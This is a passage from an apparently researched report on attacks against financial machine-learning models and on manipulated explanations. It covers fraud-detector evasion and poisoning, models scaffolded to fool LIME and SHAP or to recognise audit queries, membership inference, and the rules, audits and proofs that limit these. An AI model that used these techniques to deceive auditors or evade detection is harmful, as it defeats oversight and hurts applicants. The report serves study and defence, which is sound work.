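*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulates a criminal who combines evasion with poisoning. The criminal has infected the devices of 30 bank customers and can see their past transfers and send money in their names. Before sending a transfer, the criminal tests it on an imitation of the bank's detector. If the real detector accepts the transfer, the bank mislabels the theft as legitimate and uses it to retrain the detector one or two weeks later. Larger thefts may then look normal to the detector. The criminal doesn't need to edit any labels, unlike the attacker in the insurance experiment.

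The simulation used about 470,000 real transfers from an Italian bank, with artificial frauds added, and ran for eight weeks. The table shows the total stolen from the 30 customers when the bank retrained every two weeks. The ranges cover three strategies, from cautious to greedy.

| Detector | Criminal knows nothing about it | Criminal knows everything about it |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €42,000 to €65,000 | €265,000 to €347,000 |
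| XGBoost, another tree ensemble | €147,000 to €265,000 | €363,000 to €468,000 |
| Neural network | €218,000 to €309,000 | €461,000 to €555,000 |
| Logistic regression | €231,000 to €300,000 | €362,000 to €871,000 |
| Support vector machine | €187,000 to €350,000 | €836,000 to €1,029,000 |

A bank can understand its fraud detector's decisions and still be vulnerable to fraud. Logistic regression is the easiest of these detectors to explain, but when the criminal knew nothing about the detector, it led to losses 3.7 to 5.5 times as large as the random forest did.

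The simulation probably overstates the amounts stolen, because it assumes that only the detector can stop a theft. Real customers would sometimes notice the missing money and call the bank. The criminal also needs real transfers to train the imitation, and Paladini and colleagues accept that these are hard to obtain.

As a defence, they altered legitimate transfers to resemble a careful thief's, then added those the detector missed to the training data, labelled as fraud. When the criminal had limited knowledge, this almost completely stopped thefts from the bank that used XGBoost. With the random forest, it protected at least 95% of the victims. It worked less well with a sixth detector, which asks analysts to label selected transfers, and in some tests of that detector thefts increased. Against a criminal who knew everything, including the defence, it generally reduced losses by 18% to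 84%.

The defence also raised the number of false alarms by between 13% and 83%, depending on the detector. A bank that wrongly stopped 1,000 transfers a week would then wrongly stop about 1,130 to 1,830.

### Extra purchases on a customer's record

Some credit models use a customer's card payments directly as input. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, attacked neural networks that predict default from these payments, using a dataset of 332,216 customers. Because customers can make new payments but cannot edit past ones, the attacker used an imitation of the bank's model, trained on separate data, to choose extra purchases.

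The best of these attacks added six purchases to records that averaged 268 and changed 56% of the predictions. The paper's text gives a success rate of 80% or more, which Zeng and colleagues repeat, but the paper's own results for credit default contradict it. The 56% includes customers whose prediction changed from repayment to default, which no applicant would want. When the imitation and the real model had different designs, the share of predictions changed fell to 36%.

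A separate network trained to detect the attack made almost no mistakes on the credit data, probably because the attack kept using a small set of merchant types. Retraining the model on altered records also stopped most of the attacks, but one that used more typical purchases still sometimes succeeded.

### How explanations help defenders and attackers

An altered application can contain ordinary values and still receive an unusual explanation, for example if a minor entry outweighs income. Straus, Andreev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining to defend*, use this idea to protect neural networks in peer-to-peer lending. They trained a second model on altered applications, which made it resistant to attack but slightly less accurate on honest ones. A switch based on SHAP explanations sends applications that look altered to the resistant model and the rest to the ordinary one.

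The switch resisted attacks as well as using the resistant model for everyone, and its ROC AUC on honest applications was 0.054 higher. ROC AUC is the chance that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random customer who repaid. The switch ranks about five more of every 100 such pairs correctly, which is a substantial gain for a lender. However, an attacker who knows about the switch could try to keep the SHAP values ordinary as well. The explanation-aware backdoors already do something similar with image classifiers.

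Defenders can also use these attacks. In *PermuteAttack*, Hashemi and Fathi (2020), who worked at the Royal Bank of Canada and its research institute, propose testing credit models with small changes to the input that alter the decision. Each change is also a counterfactual explanation, and a validator can judge whether so small a change should have affected the decision.

An attacker can use the same information to get a high-risk application approved. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony altered 82 German Credit applications that a model had correctly refused, and got all of them approved. In one case, changing only the checking account entry, from a small balance to no account, lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127, below the cut-off of 0.192. A counterfactual explanation could have identified the same entry.

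The Sony team also used feature importance to choose which entries to alter, favouring those that matter to the model but that human reviewers seldom check. With one attack method, this reduced the number of altered entries that a reviewer would check from 592 to 214. A bank can use the same ranking to decide what to verify, starting with the entries that matter most in its explanations.

It is less clear how much such information helps a fraudster. Zeng and colleagues describe a study in which limiting attacks to a few well-chosen features reduced the number of trial transactions by about 75%. But in a simulation by Paladini and colleagues, a criminal who knew the detector's features and retraining schedule did not consistently steal more than one who knew neither. Fraudsters can also learn without explanations, through attacks like the one in *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which uses reinforcement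 learning, a form of trial and error, against card-fraud detectors. Explanations probably save attackers time, but withholding them would not stop a patient attacker.

Explanations can also leak private information. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. For a credit model, this could reveal that the person once borrowed from that lender. Models often fit their training records more closely than new ones, so they tend to make more confident predictions on those records, and it takes a larger change to reverse the decision. Shokri, Strobel and Zick showed that gradient-based attributions can reveal membership, and Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel showed the same for the distance to a counterfactual.

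The attacker needs most of the person's record to request the explanation. A lender that sends one letter to each applicant therefore gives away little. An online service that explains any record a user enters is much more exposed. Rounding the figures or limiting the number of requests would reduce the risk, but would also make the service somewhat less useful to honest users.

### Experiments and confirmed incidents

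Researchers carried out all the attacks on financial models described above. Cartella and colleagues came closest to a real fraud when they submitted 44 altered fraudulent transactions to a live system, which they do not identify. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six (14%) without human review. With so few transactions, the true acceptance rate could be from about 6% to 27%. Ghamizi and colleagues write that a check of the bank's historical data "revealed remarkable results for the last year", but they do not say whether it found any attacks.

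In 2016 the British trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty in the United States to spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to make supply or demand look larger than it is. The order-book attack relies on a similar deception. But spoofing can also mislead human traders and simple programs, so the case does not show that Sarao fooled a machine learning model.

The experiments on manipulated explanations include no confirmed case from a real lender, and Slack, Aïvodji, Laberge and their colleagues all invented the dishonest companies they studied. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no lender has manipulated explanations, because academic researchers seldom see a bank's internal records or a regulator's case files. Banks also limit what researchers can publish. BGL BNP Paribas, for example, did not let the Luxembourg team reveal which features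 its model uses. Deceived applicants may also never complain to a regulator.

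## What bank supervisors and courts ask of explanations

Bank examiners can ask for a model's files, and courts can order a company to disclose how it scored a customer, so both can obtain records that researchers seldom see. None of the main rules on bank models or credit refusals specifically addresses manipulated explanations, but several require lenders to give the true reasons for their decisions. A false explanation can therefore break the law even if it looks complete to the reader.

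### Model risk management

Model risk management is the set of rules and practices a bank uses to document, validate and monitor its models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model risk management guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States for the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors around the world. Few other countries had such guidelines. Most guidelines focus on models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, not on models that decide who gets a loan.

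The five countries ask for similar things. Developers must document a model's theory, assumptions and limits. Validators who did not build the model must check that it is sound and suits its purpose. Directors and senior managers must understand the model well enough to challenge it, and staff must monitor it in use. Only a couple of the guidelines mention explainability by name, but a bank can hardly do any of this with a model that nobody understands. Riskier models need stricter checks, and complexity counts as a risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it.

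This process protects a bank fairly well against a dishonest developer, because the validator is independent of the developer and can usually read the code. It protects outsiders less well against a dishonest bank, because the bank employs both the validator and the developer.

American agencies define explainability as how an AI system uses inputs to produce outputs, while the British regulator defines it as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. Someone who tests only whether people understand an explanation would accept a fairwashed rule list, because such lists are easy to understand.

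### Known limits and proposed remedies

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limits of explanation methods. A dishonest lender could exploit each of them, as the last column shows.

| Limit | What can go wrong | How a dishonest lender could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation does not match the model's actual decision | Build a model that behaves differently under SHAP |
| Instability | A small change in the input produces a very different explanation | File the most flattering of several runs |
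| Failure to generalise | The explanation does not hold for a wider population | Build a separate surrogate for each complaint |
| No ground truth | No accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete | Cite a quality score that the model also fools |
| Misleading interpretations | A false explanation looks plausible | Leave out the feature that readers would object to |

The paper mentions manipulation mainly in the notes to its list. One note cites Bordt and colleagues, who argue that post-hoc explanations fail when the parties have opposing interests. Another cites Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment as evidence that people can manipulate black-box models to give misleading explanations. That description is slightly wrong, because Lakkaraju and Bastani left the model unchanged and chose a misleading surrogate for it. A validator could therefore inspect such a model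 thoroughly and find no tampering.

The proposed changes to the guidelines treat weak explanations as a technical problem. Supervisors could require banks to use models that people can understand directly, or to explain complex ones with several methods. Developers would have to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than a simpler one. If a complex model performed far better but fell slightly short of the standard for explanations, a supervisor could still allow it with safeguards, including human oversight, repeated tests of whether its outputs stay consistent, and automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions.

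Using several methods would expose a scaffold that fools only LIME, but Dimanov and colleagues fooled six methods with one altered network. Repeating tests can reveal chance variation, but not background data chosen to mislead. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also suggest that third parties run some of the consistency tests. This would help more if the third parties also chose the test cases and background data.

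One proposal for models that calculate capital is a stricter output floor, a minimum for the capital requirement that a bank's own model can produce. The floor limits the damage even if every explanation of the model is false, but it does not help an applicant whom the bank has refused.

Insurance supervisors have gone further by naming particular tools. In 2025 their international association suggested that insurers could deploy complex AI if they also used tools such as Shapley values or LIME. An insurer could easily meet this condition with a scaffolded model, which Slack and colleagues designed to fool those two tools. The association does tell insurers to recognise the tools' limits and to consider simpler models where the risks are high. Its sample explanation for a customer attributes 40% of the influence on a premium to driving history, 30% to the type of vehicle and 20% to location,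 but leaves the other 10% unexplained.

### The American guidance of 2026

In April 2026 three American agencies replaced the model risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) applies to complex quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, so it covers a tree ensemble that scores borrowers. It excludes simple arithmetic, fixed rules, generative AI (such as language models) and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own). The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

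The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The agencies can still act if poor model risk management leads to violations of law or unsafe practices.

Explanations are mentioned only once, briefly: "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical than examining a model's theory when a validator assesses whether its design is sound. A bank can therefore choose the comparison and not compute SHAP values at all. Validators should also check the model's predictions against later outcomes, but this check will not reveal scaffolding, because a scaffolded model makes its usual decisions on real applicants.

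The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance with its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin also withdrew a 2021 handbook booklet and 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the booklet as a leading example of rules on explainability. The booklet required a bank with a hard-to-evaluate model to determine whether the level of explainability suited the model's use. The new guidance has no equivalent passage.

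Because the guidance leaves out generative AI, it covers the model that scores the applicant but not the language model that turns the SHAP values into a refusal letter. SHAP arguably fits the definition of a model, because it uses a theory from economics to turn data into numerical estimates. A bank that treated SHAP as a model would document SHAP's background data and have someone independent validate the choice of that data.

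On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the ability to explain or trace outputs among six factors that examiners may consider. Tracing is more useful than explanation against manipulation because it could give examiners the instructions and rejected drafts behind a refusal letter. However, the framework creates no new requirements, and mostly describes what banks "may" document or "could" consider, according to another law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

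The OCC's spring 2026 risk report named a lack of explainability and data poisoning as challenges of advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). By June, examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in lending, according to unnamed sources cited in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The agencies were gathering information at that stage, and examiners who know where a bank uses AI still need to check whether its explanations are true.

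### Models from vendors

Banks generally have the same duties for models they buy as for models they build, but they often lack the information to fulfil those duties for bought models. Among the countries that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed, Japan accepts validation based on the best available information, while the United Arab Emirates requires a bank to treat a vendor's model as unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it. The Emirati rule, if applied in Britain, could disqualify models at half the firms in the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority.

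The 2011 American guidance let banks rely more on benchmarks and on sensitivity analysis, in which a validator changes the inputs and checks how the outputs change. A scaffolded model could fool sensitivity analysis as it fools LIME and SHAP, because all three rely on altered inputs. Comparing the model's recorded decisions on real applicants with those of a benchmark avoids this problem.

Under the 2026 guidance, a bank should still understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, even if the vendor withholds the code. The agencies have also proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on third parties. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, the proposal would let banks accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical or they have few alternatives. This might apply to a bank whose only suitable vendor refuses to show its code.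 Comments on the proposal closed on November 16, 2026.

### A phone contract in Vienna

Applicants also have rights, and a leading European case on them is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in 2025. A mobile operator had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough.

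CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency objected that this would reveal a trade secret. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that the agency had broken the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) because it had not told CK enough for her to understand the result. The agency had given her a score and said that certain social and demographic facts about her had received equal weight. Vienna's city council then declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the agency had done enough. The agency had told CK nothing more since the ruling, and she took the council to an administrative court in Vienna.

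More seriously, that court noticed that the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment had led to a refusal. It saw clear indications that the information was false, and warned that the right to information would be useless if companies could give incorrect information. The CJEU did not decide whether the information was false. The discrepancy may have an innocent cause, such as a separate score that the agency calculated for the phone company. Even so, the case comes closer to a false explanation from a real company than any of the experiments on manipulated explanations.

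The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed the formula for her score, the facts about her that went into it, the value the agency assigned to each fact, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. The expert said the agency should also supply scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

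Checking the explanation of CK's score requires other people's scores. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of five facts. CK's own record gives one equation with five unknown weights, so infinitely many sets of weights fit it, including sets that give no weight to her sex. A company that has to account for only one score therefore has great freedom to invent the reasons for it. With the facts and scores of five sufficiently different people, only one set of weights fits, though a complex model would require many more people.

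### What counts as meaningful information

Under the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU held that this is a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used. The purpose is to let people contest the decision, and they need to know the reasons to do that properly.

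The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself. For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation.

A counterfactual is easy to understand but hard to check for omissions. The earlier letter truthfully told a 30-year-old woman what would get her approved but hid the effect of her sex. It looks like the kind of statement the CJEU had in mind, but it fails the requirement to show which personal data the lender used. She could complain about the omission only if she already suspected it.

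The Vienna court explicitly asked the CJEU whether customers must be able to verify an explanation. The CJEU answered that the explanation must describe what the company actually did, but did not say how to test this. The right to check that one's personal data are correct comes from another part of the same article and covers facts such as an address or income. A lender can use correct data and still give a false account of how it combined them.

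The judgment is firmer about secrecy. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret. An authority or court could therefore receive the records the expert wanted to check the score, even if CK could not.

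A lender cannot escape these duties by buying its scores. In an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The agency that calculates the score then owes the applicant an explanation.

### American refusal notices

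In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, normally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal one.

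A notice drawn from a scaffolded model's SHAP values would look proper but break this rule, because the values describe decisions that no real applicant receives. A lender using such a model also has a strong motive to hide its real reasons, since the same law forbids it to refuse someone because of their sex or race, and an accurate notice would show that it had done so.

The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders choose among methods for picking the reasons. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Another uses the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant receives these points, where more points are better:

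| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 10 | 20 | 16 |
| Late payments | 12 | 18 | 26 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant falls 10 points short on debt and 6 on late payments, so debt is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 6 and 14, so late payments become the main reason. For a points system that adds up the factors, these shortfalls equal SHAP values with the signs reversed. Choosing between the two methods is therefore the same as choosing SHAP's background data.

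If there were only two factors, the lender would probably list both, but with 20, the choice of method could determine whether a factor appears at all, because the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender that chose a method separately for each applicant could defend either list, but it would struggle to justify switching methods. Using one method for everyone would leave it little room to manipulate the result.

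A notice can be very short. The lender may write "length of residence" without explaining whether the applicant had lived there too long or not long enough. Language models often got the direction of an effect wrong, and a short notice makes that mistake harder to make. It doesn't prevent omissions, though, and the narrative that left out the loan amount would have been a defective notice in any format.

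### New European rules on credit

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since November 20, 2026. It now covers many small and interest-free loans and raises the upper limit for most credit agreements from €75,000 to €100,000, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026). The directive's text, reproduced on the legal website Lawplayer, gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. They can request a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. This right is broader than the GDPR's, which is aimed at fully automated decisions.

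Member states must write the directive into national law. The Dutch draft lets consumers request an explanation and a review of the decision, and requires lenders to tell them if they are refused credit, according to Mondaq's *Implementation Decree CCD II And Consultation On The Commission Rules*. Portugal had not published a draft a few months before the rules were due to apply. ECO's *Nova Diretiva do Crédito ao Consumo* notes that Portuguese consumers cannot rely on the directive directly against a private lender until Portugal writes it into law. They can still use the GDPR, which applies without a national law.

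Human intervention helps if the reviewer examines the original application and can overturn the decision. If the reviewer reads only the SHAP table, a manipulated table may mislead them as easily as it would the applicant. The reviewer also works for the lender, which may have supplied the false explanation.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and make their systems accurate and secure. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring. A private lender whose system is already in use by then must comply only if it later changes the design significantly.

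The Act requires protection against data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to cause errors. But its security duty concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to interfere with a system, which includes fraudsters and intruders but not a lender that retrains its own model to produce innocent-looking explanations. Other duties, such as keeping accurate documentation, would have to cover the lender's conduct.

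Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so most refused borrowers will probably rely on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive. Its starting date is unclear. The right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the 2026 regulation postponed the article that defines those systems but did not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions.

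### Who could find out

Under all these rules, an applicant who receives a manipulated explanation will seldom be able to detect it alone. Other people have stronger powers.

| Rule | Who can check | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance | Bank examiners | The bank's model files, but not always the vendor's code |
| GDPR | Data protection authority or court | The information they need, including trade secrets |
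| Regulation B | Bank examiners, consumer regulators, or a court if the applicant sues | Application records, which lenders must usually keep for 25 months |
| Consumer Credit Directive | The lender's own reviewer, then national authorities | Depends partly on national law |
| AI Act | Usually the financial supervisor for a bank's own systems | Documentation and data, with source code as a last resort |

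Even with these powers, an investigator may find that the necessary evidence no longer exists. To check a SHAP explanation, an investigator needs the background data, the random seed and the exact version of the model. Regulation B requires lenders to keep the information they used to evaluate an application. A lender could argue that this requirement does not cover a SHAP table, because it computed the table after making the decision. Examiners could avoid the dispute by asking banks in advance to keep these records.

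Enforcement can also take longer than most applicants will wait. The CJEU's judgment came more than five years after the Austrian court ruled in CK's favour, and it sent the case back to Vienna for a decision.

The 2026 changes to the AI Act make it somewhat easier for authorities that enforce anti-discrimination law to investigate. These authorities can ask the market supervisor for information about a high-risk system, and the supervisor must obtain it from the lender or vendor where necessary. The Act also provides for fines on companies that give authorities misleading information in response to a request, but this penalty does not cover misleading letters to applicants.

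An investigator can compare approval rates across groups without relying on the explanation, but only by knowing each applicant's group. American lenders generally may not ask about race or sex outside mortgage lending, so regulators have sometimes estimated race from surnames and addresses. The EU also restricts the use of racial and ethnic data, but the 2026 regulation lets lenders process it under strict safeguards when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

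## Whether an explanation from an interested party can be trusted

A refused applicant usually knows only the reasons the lender gives, and the lender has an interest in which reasons those are. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that post-hoc explanations cannot achieve what lawmakers want from them in this situation. They contrast this situation with cooperative settings, such as a company debugging its own model, where everyone wants the most helpful explanation.

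They argue that the lender's interests conflict with those of the applicant, who may use the explanation to contest the refusal. They also argue that many explanations fit the same decision and that there is no agreed standard for identifying the right one. They conclude that the lender can choose an explanation that suits it, without altering the model or the data, and that nobody can prove the choice wrong.

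### How far the interests conflict

Goethals and colleagues sort the motives for manipulating explanations into three groups: limiting liability, acting on the provider's beliefs, and raising profit. Their examples include hiding discrimination, deterring unwanted applicants, avoiding blame, advertising, keeping users engaged and spreading propaganda. The last two fit a social network better than a bank. They also point out that whoever supplies the explanation may not control the model. For example, a bank that uses a vendor's model can still choose which explanation of it to give.

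The interests of lenders and loan applicants conflict only partly. A lender earns nothing from a refusal, so if the applicant could soon qualify, both gain from accurate advice. Their interests conflict most when the true reason for a refusal would expose the lender to a lawsuit, which is also when the applicant most needs to know it.

Whether the two sides will deal with each other again also matters. Bordt and colleagues observe that people come to trust an expert whose explanations repeatedly hold up, and that an expert who expects further dealings has a reason to be truthful. A bank risks more by deceiving its supervisor, which it deals with for years, than by deceiving a refused applicant, who may get one letter and never return. In 2025 Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 finance professionals, who generally treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions for using AI. One warned that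 false data could bring a regulatory penalty and damage the institution's reputation. These interviews are weak evidence of honesty, though, since few people would tell an interviewer that they preferred to mislead customers.

### Many explanations for one decision

Bordt and colleagues trained an ensemble of decision trees on the Adult Income data and explained its prediction for one person using LIME, two versions of SHAP, and an attribution computed from DiCE's counterfactuals. The standard version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age, while the DiCE attribution ranked capital gains first.

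On German Credit, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. For a typical applicant on whom a tree ensemble and a logistic regression agreed, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the ensemble also worked for the logistic regression. A lender with two similarly accurate models can therefore change the available explanations by choosing between the models.

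SHAP's results also depended on the model. On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction for 94% of patients, but even for those patients their SHAP values could differ considerably. On breast cancer data, the SHAP values of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels, which had 36% accuracy, so a reader could not have relied on them to tell whether a model had learned anything.

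One objection is that the methods address different questions, so their results can differ without any being wrong. Bordt and colleagues accept this but reply that the lender still chooses the question. The experiments are also illustrations and don't measure how often the main reason changes across a whole loan book. Many of the 100 counterfactuals may be small variations on the same advice.

Developers can manipulate explanations without an elaborate plan. Goethals and colleagues cite research indicating that most developers choose between conflicting explanations by arbitrary rules, such as personal preference. A developer who prefers the most reasonable-looking explanation may regularly discard the ones that would have caused trouble.

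### Whether any explanation is correct

Bordt and colleagues compare explaining a model to clustering, in which a program sorts unlabelled data into groups and no test can prove one sensible grouping more correct than another. Researchers can reject an explanation method that ignores the model, as some saliency maps nearly did, but several reasonable methods will remain.

This argument is persuasive about how to divide credit between features, since SHAP's even split of a joint effect is only a convention, which gives a lender room to rank features as it likes. But some statements about a model are true or false whatever the convention. If a lender claims that sex had no effect on a decision, anyone who can run the model can check by changing the sex entry.

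In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados, Bordt and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could plausibly have made the decision. They prove that SHAP explanations are uninformative in this sense if the model could be any decision tree, and that gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if it could be any smooth function. An applicant who knows nothing about the lender's model is in roughly this position. The paper also derives conditions under which explanations become informative, so a recipient who knows that the model belongs to a simpler class may learn something from an explanation.

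### Fixing the method in advance

If a regulator fixed the explanation program, its settings and the background data before the lender saw any applications, the lender could no longer choose a favourable explanation. Bordt and colleagues reply that it could still choose a favourable model, because an examiner would struggle to prove that one design was less appropriate than another. However, choosing such a model is harder than choosing an explanation for each letter, since a single model has to produce convenient explanations for thousands of future applicants. A lender that trained its model to do so would be carrying out a technical attack. A fixed method therefore removes much of the easy discretion that the original argument depends on.

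Cryptography can partly enforce such a rule. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for lenders that want to keep their models secret. The lender first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. With each decision, it sends the applicant a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the agreed version of LIME on the committed model. The applicant's software can check the proof without seeing the private data behind the calculation.

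The system also prevents the lender from rerunning LIME's random sampling until it gets a flattering result. The lender commits to one random number in advance, the applicant sends another, and the program generates the altered copies from the sum of the two.

Yadav and colleagues tested this on German Credit, Adult Income and another credit dataset. For neural networks, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it about 0.12 seconds. These networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees, compared with 500 in the Luxembourg bank's overdraft model. LIME used 300 altered copies, although it often uses several thousand. Proofs for a lender's full-sized model could take much longer. Converting the networks to the number format that the proofs require also lowered their accuracy by about 1%.

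An explanation can have a valid proof and still be unfaithful. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could commit to a model trained to give innocent-looking explanations, and every proof would then pass. They suggest adding a proof of how the lender trained the model. Certificates of other properties, such as fairness, have a related weakness. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a model that passes on test data its owner knew in advance may fail on new cases. Auditors therefore need fresh data chosen independently.

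### One customer and many customers

Without such a proof, a customer has little to check. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their skin colour but tells them the club doesn't admit people in white shoes. The person can confirm that their shoes are white and that they were refused, but not that the shoes were the reason.

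They proved that a single explanation can never expose this kind of lie. For any decision, some model that ignores the forbidden feature would have made the same one, and the company can explain that model instead. Exactly half of all possible yes-or-no models that ignore the feature agree with any given decision, because each has a counterpart that makes the opposite decision in every case. Most of these models would be absurd, but the company needs only one that sounds reasonable.

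The lie becomes visible when someone else walks in wearing white shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan therefore look for two profiles that differ only in forbidden features and receive different decisions. To estimate how many comparisons this takes, they trained 30 small neural networks on German Credit, with an average accuracy of 77%. They took 50 applicants and replaced each one's sensitive entries with those of the other 49. If a share p of such pairs receives different decisions, the number of pairs needed to find at least one with probability c is

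n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

| Entries replaced | Decisions that changed | Pairs for 99% | Pairs for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Foreigner status | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

The paper gives 160 to 2,555 as the number of pairs needed for 99% confidence, but by this formula those figures correspond to 99.9%. It also appears to swap the counts for age and employment.

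No applicant could submit hundreds of applications, but a regulator with automated access could easily submit a few thousand. Finding a conflict over sex and marital status took the most pairs because those entries rarely changed the decision. A model that relied on them heavily would be much easier to catch.

The test can also fail if a service blocks users who send too many queries, or if a scaffolded model recognises the invented profiles. Finding no conflict does not prove that none exists. The test also misses discrimination through a correlated feature such as postcode, because that feature stays the same in both profiles.

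### What the hardness results cover

Customers could also pool the letters they have already received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many they would need. They treat an explanation as a simple rule, g, that should match the model, f, within some region R around the applicant. For example, the rule might be that the lender refuses people with similar incomes and more than two late payments. The auditor checks it against other applicants in the same region:

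local loss = P( g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ lies in R )

The number of letters an auditor needs depends on λ, the smallest share of applicants that any explanation's region contains. To expect ten letters from a region, the auditor needs about 1,000 in total if the region contains 1% of applicants, and about 10 million if it contains one in a million. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number required grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. With too few letters, any auditing procedure will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations.

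The regions can be extremely small. In one constructed example, any linear rule for certain cases either was wrong for at least a sixth of its region or applied to no more than 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is fewer than one person in a billion. However, the example places the data on three nested spheres, which is very different from how loan applications are distributed.

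This theorem concerns the amount of data an auditor needs, not computing time. It covers only auditors who see a random set of decisions and explanations, so an auditor who can submit cases or inspect the model might still succeed. It also excludes SHAP, which does not specify a region. A second theorem gives a procedure that works when the regions are reasonably large, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that some rule-based explanations can be audited when the data is tabular and has few features. Even then, an explanation that matches nearby decisions may mislead in some other way.

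Popoola and Sheppard credit Anders and colleagues with proving that no post-hoc method based on axioms can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones. The theorem described earlier is narrower. It concerns only gradient explanations, and projection makes those considerably harder to manipulate.

### Other ways to check a lender

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query a model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly. Under this advice, the examiner can still run their own explanation programs, which can suggest problems that nobody thought to test for. LIME, for example, revealed that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting". Applicants also still need advice on what to change, which an audit doesn't provide.

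| Check | Access needed | What it can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
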